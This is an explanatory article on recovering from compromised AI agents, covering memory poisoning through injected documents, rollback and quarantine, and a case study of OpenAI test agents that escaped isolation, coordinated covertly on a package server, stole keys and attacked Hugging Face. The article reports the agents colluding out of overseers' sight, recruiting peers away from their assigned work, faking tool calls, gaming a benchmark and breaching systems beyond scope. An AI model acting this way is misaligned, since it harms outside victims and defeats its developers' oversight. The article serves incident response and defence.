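# Recovering from a turned AI agent: rollback, memory quarantine and damage assessment

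## What is a turned AI agent, and what survives a restart?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little supervision. Besides the model, it has written instructions, tools such as an email client or a code interpreter, credentials that give those tools access to other systems, and usually persistent memory in the form of notes, summaries or records that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, a full description of an agent must also cover its skills, software dependencies, sub-agents and the messages between them.

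A turned agent is an AI agent that used to serve its owner and now serves the aims of another party or agent, whether or not it "knows" this. The term comes from espionage, where the closest human parallel is the mole, a member of an organisation, usually an intelligence service, who secretly works for an adversary. A service that exposes a mole carries out a damage assessment to establish what the mole could reach, what the mole did, and what the service can no longer trust. The owner of a turned agent needs to do the same. Unlike the service, the owner can also switch the agent off and restart it, but this may achieve little.

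An agent can do harm without having been turned. An agent that misreads a spreadsheet and bills the wrong customer has malfunctioned, and there is no hostile input to find. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a method for investigating AI systems after an incident, with harmful behaviour without any attack as the null hypothesis. An outsider who steals the agent's access token has not turned the agent either. The agent's memory may be clean, and revoking the token may be enough to end the outsider's access, but the mail server's log can look the same as if the agent had been turned. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore advise recording the identity behind every tool call.

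Most of the experiments below turn an agent by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document, web page or email that the agent reads, and the model follows them. Other agents can also turn an agent, either by persuading it with arguments or by passing on a message that each recipient repeats to the next. Or an attacker may tamper with training, so that the hostile behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, describes one form of this, the backdoor, which is hidden functionality that activates only under specific conditions, such as when the model receives a secret phrase.

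### A false rule about invoices

Suppose an agent that handles a small company's correspondence summarises a PDF from a supplier, and a sentence in the delivery terms says that the user likes a copy of every outgoing invoice to go to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the sentence as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, uses a similar case to show this difference.

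They describe the mechanism with two operations. When session $t$ ends, the memory system updates its store, $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in the session, including the text of the PDF. When the next request $x_{t+1}$ arrives, a search returns the relevant entries, $c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$, and the system gives them to the model with the request. So on Thursday, when the user asks the agent to bill a client, the search finds an entry about invoices. The PDF is no longer in the model's context, and the entry looks like the user's own wish.

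Each step in this chain can fail, and Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They gave models news articles, legal filings, code and other documents containing a hidden request to store a false memory. When the false memory concerned an action and the model itself decided what to store, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. The researchers then put false memories into the store and gave the agents new tasks. A memory manager retrieved the false memory 94 to 98% of the time on related tasks and 13 to 18% of the time on unrelated ones. Once the false memory was in the model's context, the agent did what the attacker intended in 60 to 89% of the related tasks. The 60% rate was Sonnet's, so a model that seldom stores a false memory may still follow one that is already there.

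*MemSecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern across 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. The attack reached its external consequence in 50.3% of cases. Storage and recall stopped fairly few attacks, and the largest drop, from 76.1% to 53.7%, came between recalling the poisoned entry and adopting it.

A planted memory may have no visible effect for days. A researcher writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* compares the memory to an employee's notebook into which someone slips a line about requests that already have approval. The employee works normally until such a request comes in. In that researcher's 2,614 simulated attacks, some were hard to tell from normal behaviour until late in the interaction. Ordinary use does not reliably remove the entry. The planted memories in *MemPoison* (2026) stayed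 effective through 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, while the memory system consolidated, updated and forgot entries. The first bad action is therefore a poor guide to the date of the compromise, which makes it hard to choose how far back to restore.

### Poison that passes for experience

Planted memories can look like records of past successes rather than rules, as in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025). Some agents keep records of tasks they have completed well and consult the closest matches when a similar task comes up. The attack starts with a file that resembles project documentation and contains runnable code. When the agent runs it, the code builds a store of 110 records on disk. A hundred of them describe sound ways to clean and analyse data, while the other ten recommend dangerous shortcuts under tags such as "validated" and "safe". One of the ten recommends filling missing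 values with zeros and marking the job as successful, and another recommends fetching a script from a remote server and running it.

The test used DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent searched the store both by shared words and by similarity of meaning, taking up to three results from each search, so either search could retrieve a poisoned record. Over 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The attack needs no trigger phrase. Because the store sits in a shared location on disk, new sessions and other users also load it until someone purges it.

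The experiment is small and the model is now old. Srivastava and He count retrievals, but they don't report how often the agent went on to cause damage by skipping a check or running a remote script. They do show how a few bad records can crowd out a much larger number of good ones.

### Why telling the agent to stop can fail

Telling the agent to ignore the invoice rule is the natural first response, but the correction may not last. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a correction of this kind in *From Storage to Steering*. They gave agents pairs of tools that did the same job, one labelled safe and the other risky, and had the agents store a preference for the risky one. They then rebuilt the agent without the first conversation and asked it for a polite email to a collaborator. It used the risky email tool. The user then wrote that risky tools might be unsafe and asked for the safe ones.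 On later tasks, agents using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all went back to the risky tool in 100% of trials. This return of hostile behaviour after an attempted recovery is called relapse.

This happens because the correction exists only in the conversation, while the record is saved in the memory store. Whenever a task calls for the record, the system fetches it again, labelled as a long-term preference, and the model then has two conflicting accounts of what the user wants. After the session ends, the correction is gone, but the system can still fetch the record.

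The test's design made relapse more likely, because the base prompt included an instruction to follow stored preferences and the correction was a general remark, with no mention of the stored rule or request to delete it. A more specific correction might last longer. But when Xu and colleagues removed the sentence that let stored preferences outrank default guidelines, the original takeover still succeeded in 94.4% of trials with GPT-5 mini and Claude, and in all trials with Gemini. It is safer to quarantine the record itself, which means keeping it for investigation while preventing any agent or system from using it.

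Yang and colleagues distinguish between the persistence of the original entry and its spread into new ones. Suppose the office agent copies Thursday's invoice to the attacker's address, and the memory system then records the session. The store now holds a second note, which describes sending the copy as the company's normal way of billing clients. Deleting Monday's entry leaves that note in place. All five memory systems in the benchmark were vulnerable to poisoning, though to very different degrees.

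### Where a compromise can remain

Memory is the best-studied hiding place, but a turned agent has others, and ending the session clears almost none of them.

| Place | Does ending the session remove it? | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Current context (the text the model is working from) | Usually, unless the system saves the conversation and reloads it | The text of the PDF |
| Persistent memory and summaries | No | The invoice rule, and later notes that repeat it |
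| Files and tool settings | No | An altered start-up file, or a forwarding setting in the mail client |
| Server-side caches | Not reliably | A copy of the PDF in a search index |
| Credentials | No; they work until they expire or someone revokes them | A mailbox token that the agent disclosed |
| Other agents' memories | No | The same rule in the bookkeeping agent's notes |
| Model weights | No; a restart loads the same weights | Nothing, unless someone trains a model on the agent's records |
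| Effects in the outside world | No | Invoices already in the attacker's inbox |

A restart can bring the compromise back, because many agents load their stored state when they start. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has an instruction to read its two most recent daily memory files at the start of each session, according to the forensic study *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If the false rule is in one of those files, the model receives it again after a reboot.

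Caches differ in how long they last. A model server uses a key-value cache to hold intermediate results for the text it is processing, and may overwrite it within or between requests. Search indexes and retrieval caches last longer, and Xu and colleagues count them among the paths by which hostile content enters an agent's long-term state.

Replacing the model addresses only one row of the table. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which works through a scenario of dormant compromise, warns responders against assuming that a new model ends the incident. It lists things to examine, including adapters (small sets of add-on weights), start-up prompts, skills, plug-ins, hooks that run code automatically, memory databases and summaries. Conversely, malicious code in a plug-in does not show that anyone has tampered with the weights.

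*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains why habits from simpler systems mislead here. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its owner only needs to check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. But once stored state can authorize later actions, a clean prompt is not enough, because the harm is already in the store. The survey also found that research concentrates on how agents accumulate and retrieve state, and that much less of it covers how to recover that state.

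### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

The recommended steps for responders are, roughly in order, to stop the agent, preserve the evidence, scope the damage, restore a sound state and verify the result. For the office agent, scoping means finding every session that retrieved the rule and every artifact those sessions left behind. An artifact is anything the agent produced that outlasts its session, such as a document, message or account. The search depends on provenance, the record of the inputs and earlier items that each item came from.

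Restoring can take several forms. Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved before the compromise. Replay runs the recorded events again without the hostile input, which preserves the week's legitimate work. Compensation offsets effects that can't be undone, as a refund offsets a payment. Verification then has to include fresh sessions in which the agent has ordinary invoices to send, since a relapse would appear there.

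The first two steps conflict. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. Memory on the processor chips disappears first, then the context; weights and training data last longest. If nobody logged the context, it is usually lost when the request ends. Killing the office agent's process stops the leak but may also destroy the only exact copy of the context. A log entry showing that the agent opened the supplier's PDF is little help if the supplier has since replaced the file.

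The Coalition for Secure AI's framework calls for forensic copies before containment. Its containment measures for a model with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A responder who does either before making the copies may erase the false rule or the means of tracing it.

Most of the other guidance avoids the dilemma by taking away the agent's powers without changing its state. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, advises responders to revoke credentials, block outbound traffic, freeze queues and take snapshots of the agent's working environment. An unofficial playbook from AI Investigations (2026) tells them to cancel the credentials at the services that accept them, then suspend the process instead of killing it. The agent can then no longer send an invoice, but its session can still be copied. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also says containment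 should be reversible, but puts stopping ongoing harm first. That priority seems right when money is leaving an account and revoking the credentials would take too long, in which case the owner kills the process and accepts a poorer record.

Suspending the agent preserves only what is on the owner's machine. The model often runs on a provider's servers, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering the contents of chip memory there as largely aspirational. An orderly shutdown is also risky. In the design that Yang and colleagues tested, the memory system writes when a session ends, so closing Monday's session stores the rule. In other products, a separate memory manager writes memory in the background after the conversation. Stopping the agent therefore has to include stopping whatever writes its memory.

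Much of the conflict disappears if the evidence already exists somewhere else. OpenClaw's session logs record the content of the agent's file operations, so investigators can rebuild earlier versions of its memory files. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full context in tamper-proof form, since a compromised agent may alter its own logs. They also point out that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum log retention period of six months, and that a compromise planted in small steps could go unrecognised for longer. The Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

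## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face recover in July 2026?

The fullest public record of a recovery from turned agents comes from July 2026. Agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had one clean-up to do, while OpenAI had two because agents had already taken over one of its servers in June. OpenAI's first fix for that takeover worked for about two days.

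### Agents that turned each other

These agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and no outside enemy had turned them. Some of the benchmark's tasks may be impossible. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its tests. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplies them with software packages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

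Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of whom took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. After agents found a way in on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. They recognised that it was out of scope and unethical, but joined because the group's research might help them all and because they were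 generally inclined to help their peers.

The word "turned" fits some of these agents better than others. Nobody had turned the agent that founded the board, which was still trying to pass its own test, though by forbidden means. But some agents tried to recruit peers with little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those peers' own tasks but give the group information. The peers that agreed abandoned the work OpenAI had given them and worked for another agent instead. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which may be why they gave so much weight to a peer's message, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that.

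For the responders, this meant that there was no intruder to expel and no poisoned document to delete.

### The first clean-up

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the tests. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to agents that were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

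The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders trying to restore it found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch had erased every message on the old board. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared login that agents had used, blocked the paths they had exploited, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

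This was a sound response to a compromised server. OpenAI secured the evidence before it rebuilt, which is presumably how it could later date the first file agents wrote there to 20 April and their first message to 12 May. The repairs also seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed around midday on 6 July.

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. Three hours later, agents reached the public internet, and by the following afternoon they were exchanging messages on the server again. At about 23:00 on 8 July, another agent started what became the main board, where more than 50 agents were active within a few hours.

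### What the rebuild left unchanged

The rebuild emptied the server but did not change the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that had gone through training while the earlier board and the improvised internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious unintended communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Unlike in the office example, where the model's weights stayed clean, the habit may have been in the weights, in which case neither deleting the messages nor restoring the server to an earlier date would have removed it.

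How much the training contributed is uncertain. OpenAI thinks the experience probably made a message board a more obvious idea. But the agent that founded the main board did not know about the one other agents had started that afternoon. It concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that many agents used the same server, and thought of asking them for help. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the tests, also joined the board. A capable model with an unsolvable task, plenty of time and a shared server might try the same thing without that training. Giving the same tasks to a checkpoint from before the first board would help distinguish these explanations.

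Other causes also remained. The benchmark still contained the impossible tasks, and some agents had budgets that let them run for days. All the agents still shared one package server, which had other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. OpenAI had closed the route that agents used in June, but the agents found others in July.

The responders also lacked information that colleagues already had. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in May, and on-call staff had seen the same thing on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were not aware of the board or the significance of its messages. They treated the episode as a break-in to a server and repaired the server. If they had known that the agents were working together, they would have had a reason to keep the tests paused until someone had examined the model.

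### Hugging Face rebuilds

The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board went silent at the same time, including some coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an external process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents were responsible. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the flaws through which the agents entered, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. Its checks found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and no problem in its published software packages. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

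Hugging Face used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

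*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical timeline that covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. An employee who worked on the timeline found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The total is therefore a better measure of the agents' activity than of the damage they did.

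Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from the benchmark across its machines, and the team could not tell this harmless code from a real rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in a system. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. Rob Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), defended this approach in an article for SANS, a security training institute, arguing that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that the agents may partly have hallucinated.

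The rule means rebuilding some machines that were fine, but nobody has to judge an agent's intentions correctly. It requires a clean copy to rebuild from. Hugging Face had clean images of its servers, but OpenAI had only earlier checkpoints of its research model, and the same training might already have affected those.

The two companies' accounts of what the agents took do not quite match. Lee wrote on 27 July that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data. According to OpenAI's August report, an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account, and agents also took rows from private datasets and four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The file belonged to a security benchmark, so the companies may mean different things by "user data".

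### The way back in on 19 July

OpenAI had still not noticed its own part in the intrusion when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only about a week after the breach.

Meanwhile the package server was still running. On 13 July agents had stolen the key it used to sign administrator credentials, and nobody had replaced the key. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the server's cache that required no login. The new agents used the key material and code to gain administrator access again.

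These agents could now create new credentials at any time, so they needed no memory of the earlier attack and no surviving foothold. The 6 July rebuild had emptied the cache, so the material presumably dated from the days since. Replacing the signing key might have prevented this relapse, but locking away the first model would not have.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also opened paths that may have exposed part of the internal test infrastructure to the internet.

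### The second clean-up

This time OpenAI went much further than the server, as its report shows.

| | 5 and 6 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Rebuilt it and returned it to service | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, then removed the server from the research environment |
| Accounts | Revoked agent credentials and withdrew the shared login from new workloads | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
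| Other machines | Left them running | Reinstalled compromised nodes and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage |
| Network | Restricted requests through the package server | At first denied research workloads all outbound access |
| Tests | Resumed them on 7 July | Blocked ExploitGym entirely and did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests |
| Models | Left them unchanged | Locked the research model's weights and stopped models derived from it |

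Dealing with the models took longest. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using this family of research models and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and its derivatives, which could have inherited its behavior. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted research access to it. The next day, staff found one more checkpoint from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down. A company that trains models continually may have many such checkpoints and can quarantine only those it knows about.

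OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. This quarantine limited the investigation because Wijk and colleagues could not put questions or new tasks to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol differently because it was also a public product. OpenAI argues that the agents in the tests ran without the product's safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold once it had the product's instructions and surrounding software. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results come from OpenAI's own tests and concern the model's behavior under supervision, so they do not show whether the underlying tendency is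 gone.

Preserving evidence helped OpenAI discover what had happened. The agents had used someone's account on an outside storage service to keep files, and OpenAI copied the files before removing them. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server while investigating.

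OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause agents' activity if they can't establish that a serious alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it. The alerts come from a monitoring system that reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Under the pause rule, the alarm of 27 June would probably have stopped the tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

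### How far the damage assessment reached

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to conduct a narrow investigation. They spent six days at its offices, unpaid, and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how far the security compromise went, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the researchers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where the text marked it.

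OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked.

Nobody could read all this in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits. Sol made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it. Their understanding changed greatly from visit to visit, and Cotra told reporters that they did not understand the complex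 way the agents organised themselves until the last day, according to The Indian Express.

The largest gap is the events of 19 July, for which outsiders have only OpenAI's account. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in the same article that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it. He has a point, since that compromise is the clearest case of a clean-up that missed something. OpenAI's account includes some reassuring checks. For instance, agents had planted their own version of a trusted test image in the package server's cache, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it.

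OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs and kept finding more problems. By 28 July it had found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other tests had used a few more. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on 16 September the company disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical, though it had discovered them only months after they happened.

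### Late notice to Australia

On 19 June, before either clean-up, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It visited three government websites in all and opened private files containing general Medicare data. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' health records.

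The harm seems to have been small, but OpenAI was slow to notify the Australian government. Government documents cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to a low-level public inbox and took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

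Hugging Face had noticed its intruder and could start replacing credentials immediately. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends on the agent's owner to report it, and its logs may expire in the meantime. Manifold Security collected 59 public incidents in which agents did unintended harm, and found a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and public disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without those details, another company running the same model can't easily tell whether it has the same problem.

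Australia responded on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents within a set time. The government will also create a regulator that can impose penalties. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report, and conceded that reporting was voluntary for now.

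### New scrutiny in November

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself reported more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

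In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which should give it a view of training that the summer inquiry lacked. Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

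## How far back should the agent be rolled back?

The checkpoint has to come from before the agent read the first hostile input. Suppose the office agent read the supplier's PDF on Monday, and its owner discovers on Thursday that an invoice has gone to a stranger. The agent did nothing wrong on Wednesday, but Wednesday's checkpoint already contains the false rule from the PDF, so an agent restored from it would send the next invoice to the stranger too.

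Automatic rollback can make the same mistake. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, restores the most recent checkpoint as soon as it confirms an attack. Its checkpoints include the agent's memory, so restoring one removes anything planted since it was saved. That is enough if the attack is caught while the agent is reading the PDF, but by Thursday the most recent checkpoint contains the rule, and restoring it would leave the rule in place.

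Delays like this are normal when the attack goes through memory. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a policy in OpenClaw's memory that made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. Even without an attacker, errors tend to start long before anyone can see them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to their origins. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88, the fault entered before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive.

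Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it. These figures are rough because an AI model traced the faults and no human has checked a sample of its records.

### Dating the first hostile input

Investigators can narrow down when the agent was turned. The latest possible date is that of its first bad action. The earliest is the last time someone independently checked the agent's state, or the day it first had access to the channel the attack came through. For example, if the supplier's first email arrived three weeks ago, the supplier's PDF can't have turned the agent before then.

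To narrow the range, they work backwards from the bad action. They find the memory entry that the agent retrieved before sending the invoice, then the session that wrote the entry, then whatever the agent read in that session. Each step needs a record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software around the model write one whenever content moves between the outside world, the context, the session history and memory. The record gives the time, the source, and an identifier and hash (a short digital fingerprint) for what went in and what came out. It also includes a hash of the previous record, which exposes later edits. The model does not help write these records, since it may misreport what it read.

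In a test on 120 runs with injected faults, the full records led to the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of cases. The rate fell to 48.3% without the links between pieces of content, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia chose the six kinds of fault themselves and had designed the records to catch such faults, so 98.3% is probably a best case. The 16.7% is more worrying, because a tool-call log may be all that an owner has.

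Timestamps in the memory store help date the compromise, but they can be too late. Many memory systems merge and rewrite entries, and may drop the source when they do. If the system rewrote the invoice rule on Wednesday, the entry may have Wednesday's date even if the rule arrived earlier. It is therefore safest to treat a timestamp, like the date of the bad action, as the latest the compromise could have happened. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the session records behind a memory for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise an investigator may be unable to trace an entry to its source.

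When a false rule has a delayed trigger, good behaviour is weak evidence that the agent is clean. A rule that applies only to invoices above $10,000 has no effect until the agent writes one, so two weeks of normal behaviour before Thursday would not show that the agent was clean during that time. Searching the old checkpoints is more useful. Once investigators know the text of the false rule, they can look for the first saved memory that contains it, without running the agent. This dates only that entry, and the same attacker may have planted others in different words, so investigators also have to check what else came from that source.

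Researchers faced this problem on ordinary computers long before agents existed. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a paper by the developers of the Taser recovery system, explains that Taser works well when an attack happens in one session and leaves few traces. Many attacks span several sessions, and it is hard to link those sessions together. The same difficulty would arise if an attacker had sent the office agent a harmless-looking test message two weeks before the PDF.

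### Weighing relapse against lost work

Often the evidence leaves several possible dates. Going back too little risks a relapse, and going back too far throws away good work. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, puts the two costs together. The owner chooses the checkpoint age $t$ that minimises

$$F(t)\cdot L + c(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the chance that the compromise is older than $t$, $L$ is the cost of a relapse, and $c(t)$ is the cost of the work that the owner loses or has to replay.

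Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that the compromise began within the last 3 days, a 30% chance that it began 4 to 10 days ago, and a 10% chance 11 to 30 days ago. Each day of lost work costs $1,000. The owner has checkpoints that are 3, 10 and 30 days old.

| Checkpoint age | Chance the compromise is older | Lost work (dollars) | Total if a relapse costs 50,000 | Total if a relapse costs 400,000 |
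|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 40% | 3,000 | 23,000 | 163,000 |
| 10 days | 10% | 10,000 | **15,000** | 50,000 |
| 30 days | 0% | 30,000 | 30,000 | **30,000** |

With the cheaper relapse, the 10-day checkpoint is best. Going back 30 days would cost another $20,000 in lost work, while removing a 10% chance of losing $50,000 is worth only $5,000. With the expensive relapse, removing that 10% chance is worth $40,000, so the 30-day checkpoint is best. The 30-day checkpoint becomes the better choice when a relapse costs more than $200,000.

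The example also shows how much finding the date is worth. If the owner knew which of the three periods was right, it would lose $3,000, $10,000 or $30,000 of work, or $7,800 on average. Without that knowledge, the expensive case costs $30,000, so an investigation that settled the question would be worth up to about $22,000 in that case and about $7,000 in the cheaper one.

The formula's probabilities are judgements, and an attacker who can alter logs or timestamps can make a compromise look more recent than it is. The cost of a relapse also varies. An owner who watches the restored agent closely may catch a relapse after one misdirected invoice, but a relapse in an agent that makes payments could ruin the company. An owner who can't afford the worst case should go further back than the average alone would justify.

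Even an agent restored from an old checkpoint can relapse, because it may read the PDF again if the file is still in the inbox. The table's zero chance of relapse for the 30-day checkpoint doesn't account for this. An old checkpoint can also bring back software flaws that someone has since fixed.

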